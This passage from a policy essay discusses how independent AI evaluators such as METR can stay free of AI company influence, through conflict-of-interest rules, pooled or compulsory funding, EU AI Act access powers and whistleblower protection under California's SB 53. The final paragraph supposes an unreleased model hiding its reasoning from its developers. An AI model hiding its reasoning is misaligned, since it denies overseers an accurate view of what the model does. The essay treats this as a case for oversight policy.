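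Disclosure can also pressure the listener. In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but followed it more, partly because refusing would have seemed like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. A television presenter should therefore mention Amodei's shares in Anthropic before the interview, rather than leave it to him.

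Removing a conflict of interest is better than disclosing it. METR removes one by barring donations from frontier company employees, but it only discloses its social ties.

### Company money without company control

AI companies can afford to fund research on AI risk, and they ought to pay for some of it. The difficulty is keeping them from choosing the results. One of the better precedents is the Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study air pollution. Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency each supply about half of its core funding, and neither controls its research. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had a new team reanalyze the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings.

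Setting up a separate organization does not by itself guarantee independence. In 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation was legally independent, but Philip Morris was its only donor at the start, and the World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation. The Health Effects Institute had funders with opposing interests, so no single company could end its work by withdrawing funding.

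AI companies already have a small pooled fund. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. Pooling helps because a grantee who criticizes OpenAI offends only one of several donors. It helps less with findings that would hurt all the donors, such as evidence that no company can safely continue. A compulsory levy would deal with that, since a company can't withdraw money it is legally obliged to pay. National banks in the United States already fund their federal supervisor through compulsory fees.

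### Rights that a company can't withdraw

The European Union has gone furthest toward a legal right of access. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require the company to provide access, including to source code, and fine it for refusing. These powers took effect in August 2026. METR already has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If METR had legal access, Anthropic could not respond to a harsh report by shutting it out.

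Air accident investigations show how to use insiders' knowledge without giving them control. After a crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board lets the manufacturer and the airline join the investigation because they know the aircraft best. They help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but they can't take part in the board's analysis or write its report. If the Hugging Face attack had been investigated this way, OpenAI's engineers would have taken part, but people OpenAI could not fire would have drawn the conclusions.

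A legal right doesn't prevent evaluators from becoming too friendly with the company. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed Carmen Segarra inside Goldman Sachs as an examiner. She lost her job in 2012 and later released secret recordings of her colleagues. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding against Goldman, which the Fed denied. Rotating staff regularly and making evaluators wait before they can work for the company would help, though both are hard to arrange when so few people have the skills.

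Whistleblower laws protect people who already have access. Most of them cover reports of illegal acts, but the "right to warn" letter pointed out that many of the AI risks that worried its signatories were not yet illegal. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain employees of the largest developers who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no law has been broken.

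However, SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify. It also covers only reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities, not reports to the public or to a private organization such as METR. If an OpenAI engineer found that an unreleased model was hiding its reasoning and told an outside evaluator without permission, SB 53 would probably not stop OpenAI from firing her. California could close that gap by also protecting reports to accredited evaluators.
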